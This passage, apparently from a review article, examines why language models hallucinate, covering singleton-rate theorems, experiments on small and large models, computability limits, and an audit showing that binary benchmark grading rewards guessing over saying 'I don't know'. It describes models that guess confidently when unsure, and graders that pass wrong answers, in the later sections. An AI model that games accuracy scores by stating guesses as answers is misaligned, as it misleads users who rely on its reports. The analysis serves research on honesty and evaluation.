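Over many unseen questions, good and bad luck tend to even out, so err_iiv is at least about half of the missing mass. Theorem 2 doubles err_iiv, which gives at least about the full missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that mass. The 2/K term comes from k/K in Theorem 2, because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The √N term allows for chance in both the estimate and the drawing of answers.

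For the upper bound, Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. On any other question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. When it answers a question about an unseen birthday, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

### Birthdays, capitals and pets

Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, that the model is perfectly calibrated, and that there are 100 million training examples about birthdays. The lower bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.180. The upper bound is 0.200 − 0.0005 + 0.0013, or about 0.201. The lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve therefore lies between 18.0% and 20.1%. The range depends heavily on the number of examples:

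| Training examples (N) | Lower bound for every calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (−0.708) | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With 10,000 examples, the lower bound is negative and gives no information. It becomes positive at about 330,000. The bound is weaker for small samples because the proof has to include a larger allowance for chance, not because models trained on less data make fewer errors. The upper bound applies only to the memorising algorithm. Other calibrated models, such as the one that spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, can do much worse.

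The 20% error rate is an average over very different questions. When the memorising algorithm answers, it is right about every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and wrong about nearly all the others. Singletons therefore matter because they show how much the data have missed, not because a model must get them wrong. A user who asked only about private individuals could see an error rate far above 20%, while one who asked only about celebrities might see hardly any errors.

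Nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Language models do in fact rarely get them wrong. Dates of birth and death in obituaries have a much higher singleton rate, because a newspaper may publish an obituary only once. Kalai and colleagues give unremarkable details in the notes of town meetings as another example. The birthdays of people's pets may appear once, if at all.

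These examples rely on common sense about what people publish. Kalai and colleagues chose the 20% figure as an illustration and did not measure the singleton rate of a real training corpus.

### Invented references

References to articles and books that don't exist are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala cite a case in which lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research with invented court cases. Yet published work should have a low singleton rate. Authors want people to notice their work, so a typical article appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other articles' references. Even articles that nobody cites usually appear in several indexes. The main exceptions are articles so new that nobody has mentioned them yet.

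This does not contradict either theorem, since both give only a minimum error rate. But it means that singletons cannot explain invented references, one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination, and both papers propose another cause. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but it also needs those parameters for everything else it learns. The Nature paper classes invented references as errors that come from a poor model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. This would also explain why letting a model look up references helps, even when the database contains nothing beyond its training data.

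Guo and Li's work on limited memory provides some evidence for the capacity explanation. To test their theory on real data, they took 10,000 ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify editions of books. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to tell these from invented ISBNs with realistic publisher prefixes. They also ran the test with random 13-digit numbers.

Over twelve runs, the models stored 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The results for real ISBNs and random numbers fell in the same range. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

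The models also stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in small models that Guo and Li trained from scratch. Guo and Li attribute the lower figure to their fine-tuning method, which can make only limited changes to a model. Still, the result illustrates Kalai and Vempala's point that a parameter count can greatly overstate the room for one kind of fact. The evidence is indirect because the models judged whether numbers were real and did not write references.

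How a question is defined may also matter. An article's title can appear hundreds of times in the training data, but users often ask for something more specific, such as an article that supports a particular claim. The data may never contain that request or its answer, and counting how often titles appear would not show that.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) report the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026. Kalai and colleagues cite it as largely corroborating the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. The test is not entirely independent of them, because Miao and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania, thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions. PNAS also lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai's and Vempala's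 initials and affiliations.

Miao and Kearns tested the 2024 theorem by controlling the singleton rate and calibration directly. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it. The lists came from the film database IMDb, and each named an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily combine parts of two true lists into a false one, for example by giving a film the wrong director.

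To vary the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns repeated each fact a random number of times. They drew these numbers from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. By changing the distribution's shape, they could shift the data gradually from many repeats to almost all singletons. They trained each model on 10,000 lists, had it produce 10,000 more and counted the false ones.

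As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows hallucination to stay below the singleton rate if a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did increase with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns looked only at the direction of the effects and did not check the inequality itself, because they found that the exact relationship varied too much between types of model and data. Their results therefore support the claim that more singletons lead to more hallucination, but not the specific figure of 20% hallucination for a 20% singleton rate.

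Researchers fine-tuned four language models, T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and hallucinated less.

#### Repeating some of the examples

Miao and Kearns also changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate of the original data fixed. They did this by upweighting, which means repeating some training examples. Repetition adds no new facts, so the missing mass stays the same. But it makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so the model assigns less probability to uncertain statements, which include most falsehoods.

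In the bigram models, upweighting 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. The effect was largest when there were many singletons. Upweighting every example removed the effect, because it left the relative frequencies unchanged.

For their main result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-small on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. During the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy in completing specific facts stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

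The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. In the two T5 models, repetition reduced hallucination only when it came at the end. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, while late repetition increased it. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models. Most chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 8% to 10% reduction is probably more relevant to them.

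Miao and Kearns conclude that removing duplicates from training data is not always a good idea. They warn, however, that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic. Because all four language models have fewer than a billion parameters and the biographies are far more regular than real text, the experiments are better evidence about the cause of hallucination than about how to train a modern model.

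### A test on larger models

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, mainly studied scientific discovery, using much larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. A discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the training data do not contain. The 2024 theorem allows for almost no discoveries, because it assumes that unseen facts follow no pattern. Chemistry has patterns, so a guess about a new material has some chance of being right.

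In the main experiment, the models received a set of chemical elements, a list of desired properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to name the material. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained them on materials from a November 2024 database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton in this experiment was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and kept the number of examples the same.

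Both models made more discoveries as the singleton rate rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues examined hallucination in gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, using materials they had held back from the 2024 database. Its discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts.

However, the test matches the theory only loosely. The singletons were combinations of elements, not individual facts, and each combination can include several materials. For example, water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. A discovery also had to match the recorded material exactly, so the test could have marked other suitable materials as wrong. Both models had already been post-trained, whereas the theorems mainly constrain base models.

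A dataset with more singletons usually covers more combinations of elements, which might be the real cause of the increase. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built datasets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations, and varied only how evenly the examples were spread among them. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. The researchers did not repeat this check for hallucination.

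Finally, they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times in the second stage of training, instead of once, as in the main experiment. Calibration error now rose with the singleton rate, but discoveries no longer did. As in the experiments by Miao and Kearns, repeating the data made the model less well calibrated, which weakened the effect of singletons.

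## Whether hallucination can be avoided

The study's researchers seem to disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. In November 2026, Vempala told Georgia Tech, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." In OpenAI's plain-language account, Kalai and colleagues list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception and respond, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." OpenAI credits Vempala as a contributor to that account.

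Vempala's statement and OpenAI's answer are about different systems. Vempala's depends on the word "calibrated", so it applies to base models, which Theorem 1 and the 2024 theorem constrain. OpenAI's covers any system that is free to decline, including a chatbot trained to abstain more often than its training text does. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues describe the effect of pretraining more cautiously than Vempala does, as "statistical pressure towards hallucination".

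### A database and a calculator

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues support OpenAI's answer with a counterexample. A developer stores a fixed set of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, in a database and adds a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. The system answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates as long as the stored answers are right.

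One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. But the system in this counterexample can't do most of what people want from a chatbot, such as drafting a letter or summarising a report. It also may not recognise a stored question that is worded differently.

The system also fits ordinary text very poorly. Suppose the training text answers every question and the database covers 30% of them. All of the system's output is above the threshold in Theorem 2, but only 30% of the training text is, so δ = 0.7. The system rejects the other 70% of valid answers, which makes err_iiv 0.35. Twice 0.35 minus 0.7 is zero, so an error-free system doesn't contradict the theorem.

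The example does not show how useful an error-free system could be. Most of the other impossibility results are more informative about that question than about whether such a system can exist.

### Limits from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue without statistics that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an output. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination.

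Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list the models in some class, in every state of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all possible inputs in the same way. We define the correct output for input 0 to differ from model 0's output, the correct output for input 1 to differ from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

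In a stronger version, the correct output for input 100 differs from the output of every model from 0 to 100. Model 100 is wrong on input 100 and every later input, so each model makes infinitely many errors. Better training data or a different architecture would not help, because the list already includes the improved models.

This proof has little bearing on wrong birthdays or invented references. It constructs a truth that the listed models get wrong, but it does not imply that users ask about that truth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Stating a birthday takes almost no computation, and a model that gets it wrong lacks the date.

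The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it isn't the one correct output. But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model may refuse any number of questions and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still claim that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world, which is a much weaker claim than that it will hallucinate in the real one.

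Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger theorem but drew a milder conclusion in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow an input to have several acceptable outputs, and show that a single choice of acceptable outputs can make every language model err on infinitely many inputs. Such errors can still be rare, as the title indicates. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a million words, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many prompts, but hardly any users would notice.

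Imamura (2026) asked how much of the computability argument still holds when a system may abstain, in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the question becomes how many correct answers it can guarantee.

Some statements of arithmetic have a proof from the usual axioms, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program can answer "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof, and still give some response, even "I don't know", to all the rest. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof or disproof of the statement. But if the statement had neither, the search would run forever, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop it. A program that always responds and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements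 that have a proof or a disproof.

This limit does not apply to simpler subjects. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle decide correctly whether any statement is true. In practice this may take far too long, and Xu and colleagues list this arithmetic among the problems that no model limited to exponential time can solve. Imamura's theorem is about the worst case and, as Imamura points out, gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

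### Validity against breadth

Other theorists ask how much a model can say without saying anything invalid. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent picks a language from a possibly infinite list and shows an algorithm valid strings from it one at a time. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, which could stand for true statements. The algorithm never sees an invalid string.

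Theorists have known since the 1960s that an algorithm usually can't work out which language the opponent picked, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to produce valid strings. For any such list, their algorithm eventually produces only strings that are new and valid.

It does this by moving to increasingly restrictive candidate languages, so it may end up producing only a very narrow part of the true language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls this strategy natural, since the algorithm generally can't identify the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether another algorithm could avoid this loss of breadth.

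*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of languages, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-word predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth. An algorithm is consistent if the chance that its model can produce anything invalid falls to zero as the training data grow. It has breadth if the chance that its model can produce every valid string it has not yet seen rises to one. A model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth.

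For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. After a million examples, 7,301 has not appeared. It might be the exception or just rare, and valid examples alone never show whether there is an exception. An algorithm that can produce every unseen number will hallucinate if there is one. An algorithm could instead exclude the smallest number that has not yet appeared. If there is an exception, it will eventually exclude only that number, but if there isn't, it will always exclude a valid number.

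Breadth has a similar role here to calibration in Theorem 1, because both require a model to assign some probability to strings it cannot check.

An algorithm that avoids invalid strings must often miss part of the language, but the loss can be small. The cautious algorithm in the example never omits more than one number. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently obtained negative results for a strict form of breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows the same tension under every formal definition in that earlier work. But Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that an algorithm can produce only valid strings from some point on and still cover a positive fraction of the language.

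Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. If someone labels the numbers as valid or invalid, the algorithm can produce every number until it sees the exception, and then exclude it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such labels make consistency and breadth compatible for any countable list of languages. They suggest this is why post-training feedback, which marks a model's errors, could be crucial for reducing hallucination. However, the theorem guarantees success only in the limit, and correcting a model on one person's birthday does not help it with anyone else's.

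### Innovation

A miscalibrated model can still hallucinate, as the model that always answers "1 January" does. Das and Srivastava therefore looked for the weakest condition that forces hallucination in the framework of the 2024 theorem. In *Innovation*, a preprint from May 2026, they say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that are not in its training data. The total probability it gives them is its innovation rate.

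Because the training data in this framework contain no false statements, a model that hallucinates must innovate. The main theorem gives the converse. Let F be the largest number of facts there could be, and U the number of statements that are not in the training data. If a model innovates, then it hallucinates with a probability of at least

1 − F/U

The proof applies to any unseen statement the model might produce. The framework treats all U unseen statements as equally likely to be true, and at most F of them are true, so the probability that a given one is false is at least 1 − F/U. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9%.

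A second theorem concerns the amount of hallucination. For any ε between F/U and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − F/(εU))

With the same numbers and ε = 0.01, at least 90% of the probability the model assigns to new statements goes to false ones.

Das and Srivastava also show that a calibrated model must innovate if its training data are missing any facts, because calibration gives every fact some probability. A model can also innovate without being calibrated. Within this framework, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is never to go beyond the statements in the training data. A model that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition if the phrase is in its data.

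The new bound depends on the innovation rate and not directly on the amount of training data, so adding data does not by itself weaken it. One version of the 2024 bound does get weaker as the data grow, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Under the new bound, more data can still help if they lower the innovation rate.

These conclusions depend on an unusual definition of truth. In the Kalai-Vempala framework, a fact is any statement in the document distribution, the source of the training data. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. It would therefore hallucinate if it gave a correct sum that is missing from Wikipedia, but not if it repeated a mistake from an article.

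The calculator is not a counterexample to the theorem because it produces new true statements by following a rule, while the framework assumes that no rule separates true unseen statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee then becomes 1 − rF/U, which in the example above falls from 99.9% to 90% when r is 100, and to zero when r is 1,000. The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee for patternless facts such as birthdays, but a weak one for subjects that a model can partly work out.

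The paper's experiments add only a little. Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous few, on 2,350 short customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that a human judge and four language models rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which tests for nonsense more than for falsehood. In a second experiment, on the kind of synthetic biographies that Miao and Kearns used, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. Das and Srivastava say this might have been expected, because the data have so little structure.

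### What search and reasoning change

The three chatbots that gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation had not searched the web. The real title is public, so a search might well have found it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models hallucinated less when they could look up documents. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a model with outside knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth from more than its training examples.

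Reasoning helps with some errors that a search engine does little to fix. For example, it allowed DeepSeek-R1 to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. But reasoning can't recover a birthday the model has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Search and reasoning both let a system answer more questions correctly, but never all of them. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents available for search as an extension of the training data. The combined system has more facts to draw on, but it still innovates whenever it goes beyond them. For example, a search will not find a pet's birthday if the owner has never published it.

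In OpenAI's account, Kalai and colleagues note that some models score close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, but they expect accuracy in real use to stay below 100% regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason. For instance, the necessary information may be unavailable or the question ambiguous, so the model has to guess, decline or ask for clarification. Access to a search engine does not determine which of these it does, and a test that gives no credit for declining still rewards guessing.

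### What a system has to give up

A system that avoids falsehoods about facts it can neither look up nor work out must give up calibration to its training text. Users lose little from this, since they don't need a chatbot to state birthdays as often as the web does. It is harder for developers, who have to undo in post-training the calibration that pretraining encourages.

Users lose more when a system gives up breadth or declines to answer. For a question with one right answer, the two are much the same, because a system that can't safely produce the answer has to abstain. In open-ended writing, a loss of breadth could mean safe but repetitive text. If a system is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and its confidence is accurate, declining to give any of them prevents about 40 errors but also loses about 60 correct answers. To avoid every error, a system would have to decline whenever it had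 any doubt.

A model that abstains far more often than people do in its training text is no longer calibrated to that text, but it can still judge well how likely its answers are to be right. Without that judgment, it would decline the wrong questions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of calibration takes much less computation than being accurate, and can be easier for a small model. Their example is a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is.

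## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

On a test scored by accuracy, the small model in the Māori example would get no credit for answering "I don't know", while a wild guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1 and argue that it helps explain why hallucination survives post-training. The observation is easy to prove, but the explanation is harder to establish because it depends on how developers use test scores.

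### Observation 1

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response as 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one response 1. The test-taker knows the question, the possible responses and the scoring system, but not which responses earn the point. With a binary grader, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer (Observation 1).

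The proof compares abstaining, which always scores 0, with the other responses. At least one of these earns the point, so the probabilities the test-taker assigns to them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be above zero. Any response with a probability above zero has an expected score above zero, which beats abstaining. For a birthday, the probabilities of the 365 dates add up to 1, so at least one date has a probability of 1/365 or more.

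A wrong answer scores 0, the same as an abstention, so even a test-taker with badly mistaken beliefs loses no points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that the result also applies to models with access to a search engine.

The definition of a binary grader excludes questions for which declining is the correct answer, such as many in BBQ, a test of social bias. In one, two people are seen running from an explosion, and the question is which of them planted the bomb. There is no evidence against either, so "I don't know" earns the point and Observation 1 does not apply.

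Observation 1 is also about whether a model should answer, not how confident the answer should sound. Kalai and colleagues say that binary tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty. This is true of a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" when the test requires a date. But a binary grader could accept "I'm not sure, but possibly 30 September" if that date is right. The scoring rule therefore explains why a model would name a date, but not why it would leave out "I'm not sure".

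### Two models with the same knowledge

In the preprint's example, Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher under binary grading.

Suppose both models take a test of 1,000 questions. They know the answers to 600. For another 200, they have narrowed the answer down to four equally likely candidates. The last 200 are about birthdays they know nothing about.

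| Questions | Model A | Model B (expected results) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 with a known answer | 600 correct | 600 correct |
| 200 with four candidates left | 200 abstentions | 50 correct, 150 wrong |
| 200 unknown birthdays | 200 abstentions | 0.5 correct, 199.5 wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Share of questions answered wrongly | 0% | 35% |

Model B ranks higher although it knows nothing that Model A doesn't, and about 350 of its answers are wrong.

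Nearly all of Model B's advantage comes from the questions with four candidates left. The 200 birthday guesses produce about half a correct answer on average, and the rest are wrong. There is a 58% chance that they are all wrong and add nothing to the score. In OpenAI's plain-language account, Kalai and colleagues use a birthday to illustrate the incentive, and correctly say that the guessing model ends up looking better over thousands of questions. However, a thousand birthday guesses would yield fewer than three correct answers on average.

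The incentive to guess is therefore strongest where a model has partial knowledge, and very weak for the patternless facts that Theorem 3 covers, such as birthdays. Accuracy scores can explain invented birthdays only if a habit of guessing, learned on other questions where it raises the score, carries over to birthdays. This is plausible, but Observation 1 does not show it.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

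Observation 1 matters in practice only if influential tests use binary grading. To find out whether they do, Kalai and colleagues examined the tests behind four leaderboards in June 2025. They looked for popular and influential leaderboards because the field pays attention to relatively few of its many benchmarks.

Two of the four leaderboards combine existing tests. The Capabilities leaderboard of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for running many benchmarks in a standard format, uses one test for each of five capabilities. Its organisers chose the tests based on how recent and well made they were and whether leading models had already mastered them. The Open LLM Leaderboard uses six tests, three of which are also on the HELM leaderboard, so the two contribute eight different tests. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam,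 each rank models on its own benchmark.

As further evidence that these tests matter, Kalai and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI has published results for several of the ten tests, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, included six.

The table follows the preprint's summary of the audit. An asterisk means that a language model does the grading.

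| Benchmark | Leaderboard | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Questions on many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | Following detailed instructions | Automatic checks, combined into one score | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Olympiad-level mathematics | Comparison with the known answer* | None |
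| WildBench | HELM | Requests from real users | Rubric from 1 to 10* | Partial |
| BBH | Open LLM | 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Open LLM | Competition mathematics | Comparison with the known answer* | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Software problems from GitHub | The repaired code passes a set of tests | None |
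| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Difficult questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or comparison with the known answer* | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for instance, a response of "I can't find the bug" gets the same score as a faulty fix.

IFEval fits this description less well than the others. It tests whether a response follows instructions, such as to write at least 300 words and use no commas. Kalai and colleagues concede that an abstention could conceivably pass, although this would be unlikely and unintended. For example, "I don't know" would satisfy an instruction to use no commas. They also describe the grading inconsistently. The preprint's table lists automatic checks by a program, but they say in the text of both versions that language models do the grading. Either way, checking a summary's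 length and format has little to do with whether its facts are true.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports that four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model that knows nothing would average 25% by guessing and score 0% by declining to answer.

#### WildBench

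WildBench is the exception because it scores open-ended responses on a scale. GPT-4-Turbo, a language model, gives each response a score from 1 to 10 (*WildBench*, 2024). A response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. A "fair" response, which may contain factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues reason that "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user solve the problem, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with hallucinations. The benchmark then subtracts 5 from each score and doubles the result, so the abstention would get −4 or −2 and the flawed answer 0 or 2. If they are right, the one test that gives partial credit for abstaining would still score a fair answer with made-up facts higher than an abstention.

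This conclusion comes from the wording of the rubric, and Kalai and colleagues do not report how the grader scores actual abstentions. The grader also uses a checklist of 5 to 10 questions written for each task, which could make it stricter or more lenient about errors. In one example, a user wants an essay on the G20 summit, and one checklist question is whether the essay includes a significant amount of factual and empirical data. None of the six questions that *WildBench* prints is about whether the data are correct, so an essay with invented figures could satisfy all six.

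### Graders that pass wrong answers

Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks. Such graders are useful because the same correct answer can be written in different ways, such as 1.5 and 3/2. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

Such mistakes make guessing more profitable. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right, and that the grader accepts a share g of wrong answers and all correct ones. The expected score is then

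p + (1 − p) × g

A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, or about 0.3%. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, the expected score rises to about 5.3%, roughly 19 times as high. The incentive to guess about facts that follow no pattern is then no longer negligible. The best strategy may also change from giving the most probable answer to giving the one most likely to convince the grader.

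The rate at which graders accept wrong answers depends on the grader and the task. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to grade answers on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets. The benchmark's creators had found that this grader was 82.3% accurate when compared with human annotators. That figure reflects mistakes of every kind, so it does not measure how often the grader accepted wrong answers. A grader that also rejects some correct answers lowers the expected score for guessing, but never below the score for abstaining if that is 0.

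Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Ravikumar cites a review of MMLU that found an average error rate of 6.49% across its questions. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the same wrong answer earns the point, while a model that declines to answer because the question looks faulty gets no point.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy but also reports their calibration error. Models give a confidence level for each answer, from 0% to 100%, and calibration error compares this confidence with the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer but gets only 10% right, its calibration error is 80%.

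Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, found calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested. They concluded that models give wrong answers with high confidence on these questions when they should acknowledge uncertainty. They also describe calibration error as indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept this loosely, but give two counterexamples to show that it does not measure hallucination:

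- A model that always gives a wrong answer and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0%, even though it hallucinates every time.
- A model that always gives the correct answer and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, even though it never hallucinates.

The first counterexample is open to challenge, because a wrong answer labelled "0% confident" hardly counts as a hallucination if the term means stating a falsehood with confidence. Kalai and colleagues reply that withholding such an answer may be better in many applications, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings. The second counterexample does not have this problem, because a correct answer is not a hallucination, however low the model's stated confidence.

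A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and always states 20% confidence has no calibration error, yet 80% of its answers are wrong. Calibration error measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy on average, so a model can score perfectly without withholding its doubtful answers.

How Phan and colleagues chose the questions also affects the figures. They tried each question on leading models and kept only those the models failed to answer. Even a model whose confidence is accurate on ordinary questions could therefore look overconfident on this benchmark.

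### From test scores to models

In OpenAI's account, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They describe an indirect effect, through developers' efforts to raise their models' scores and their choice of which models to release.

Suppose a team has trained Model A and Model B from the earlier example as two versions of the same product. If it keeps the version with the higher accuracy, it keeps the one that guesses. The team may do this even if it dislikes hallucinations. It might later choose training data and training methods the same way, and each choice would favour guessing a little more.

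The Nature paper supports some steps of this argument much better than others:

| Step | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Binary grading makes guessing the best strategy | A proof |
| Influential benchmarks use binary grading | The audit of ten benchmarks |
| Reducing hallucination can lower accuracy | An experiment with one method on four models |
| Developers choose data, methods and releases by these scores | Assertion |
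| Models hallucinate more as a result | Assertion |

The fourth step is widely accepted. Eriksson, Purificato and other European Commission researchers also say in their review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development. But this general statement does not show how much weight any company gives to accuracy when it chooses between two versions of a model. Evidence for the last two steps could come from records of such decisions, or from a comparison of models that developers had selected by different scores. The Georgia Tech and OpenAI paper has neither, although other researchers have trained models with rewards for declining to answer.

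There is also some evidence that developers don't always go by accuracy when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a well-known benchmark. This is only one test, and the newer model may have done better on others.

Ravikumar identifies three points where scoring could matter. Developers sometimes use a benchmark such as GSM8K as training material, and its scores then reward guessing directly. Developers also use benchmark results to help decide which models to release. Finally, companies decide how a product should behave in fields such as medicine and law, where wrong answers are especially harmful. Ravikumar expects better scoring to affect mainly which models are released, and to affect training only where a benchmark doubles as training material. It would not fix companies' decisions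 about how products should behave.

On this basis, Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong in practice, because Ravikumar also says that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in deployed models. Developers can therefore make progress even if leaderboards don't change.

### Why not add a hallucination benchmark?

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that even an ideal hallucination test might have little effect if other benchmarks stay the same, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh it. Several hallucination benchmarks already exist, but Kalai and colleagues quote a statement in the 2025 AI Index that they "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

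Adding a test that penalises wrong answers may not change which model leads a leaderboard. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average score on ten accuracy tests, and Model B leads Model A by 5 points on each. The organisers then add an eleventh test, which measures the share of questions a model does not answer wrongly. Model A scores 100% and Model B scores 65%, so Model A leads by 35 points on that test. But Model B's leads on the other ten tests add up to 50 points, so it still has the higher average.

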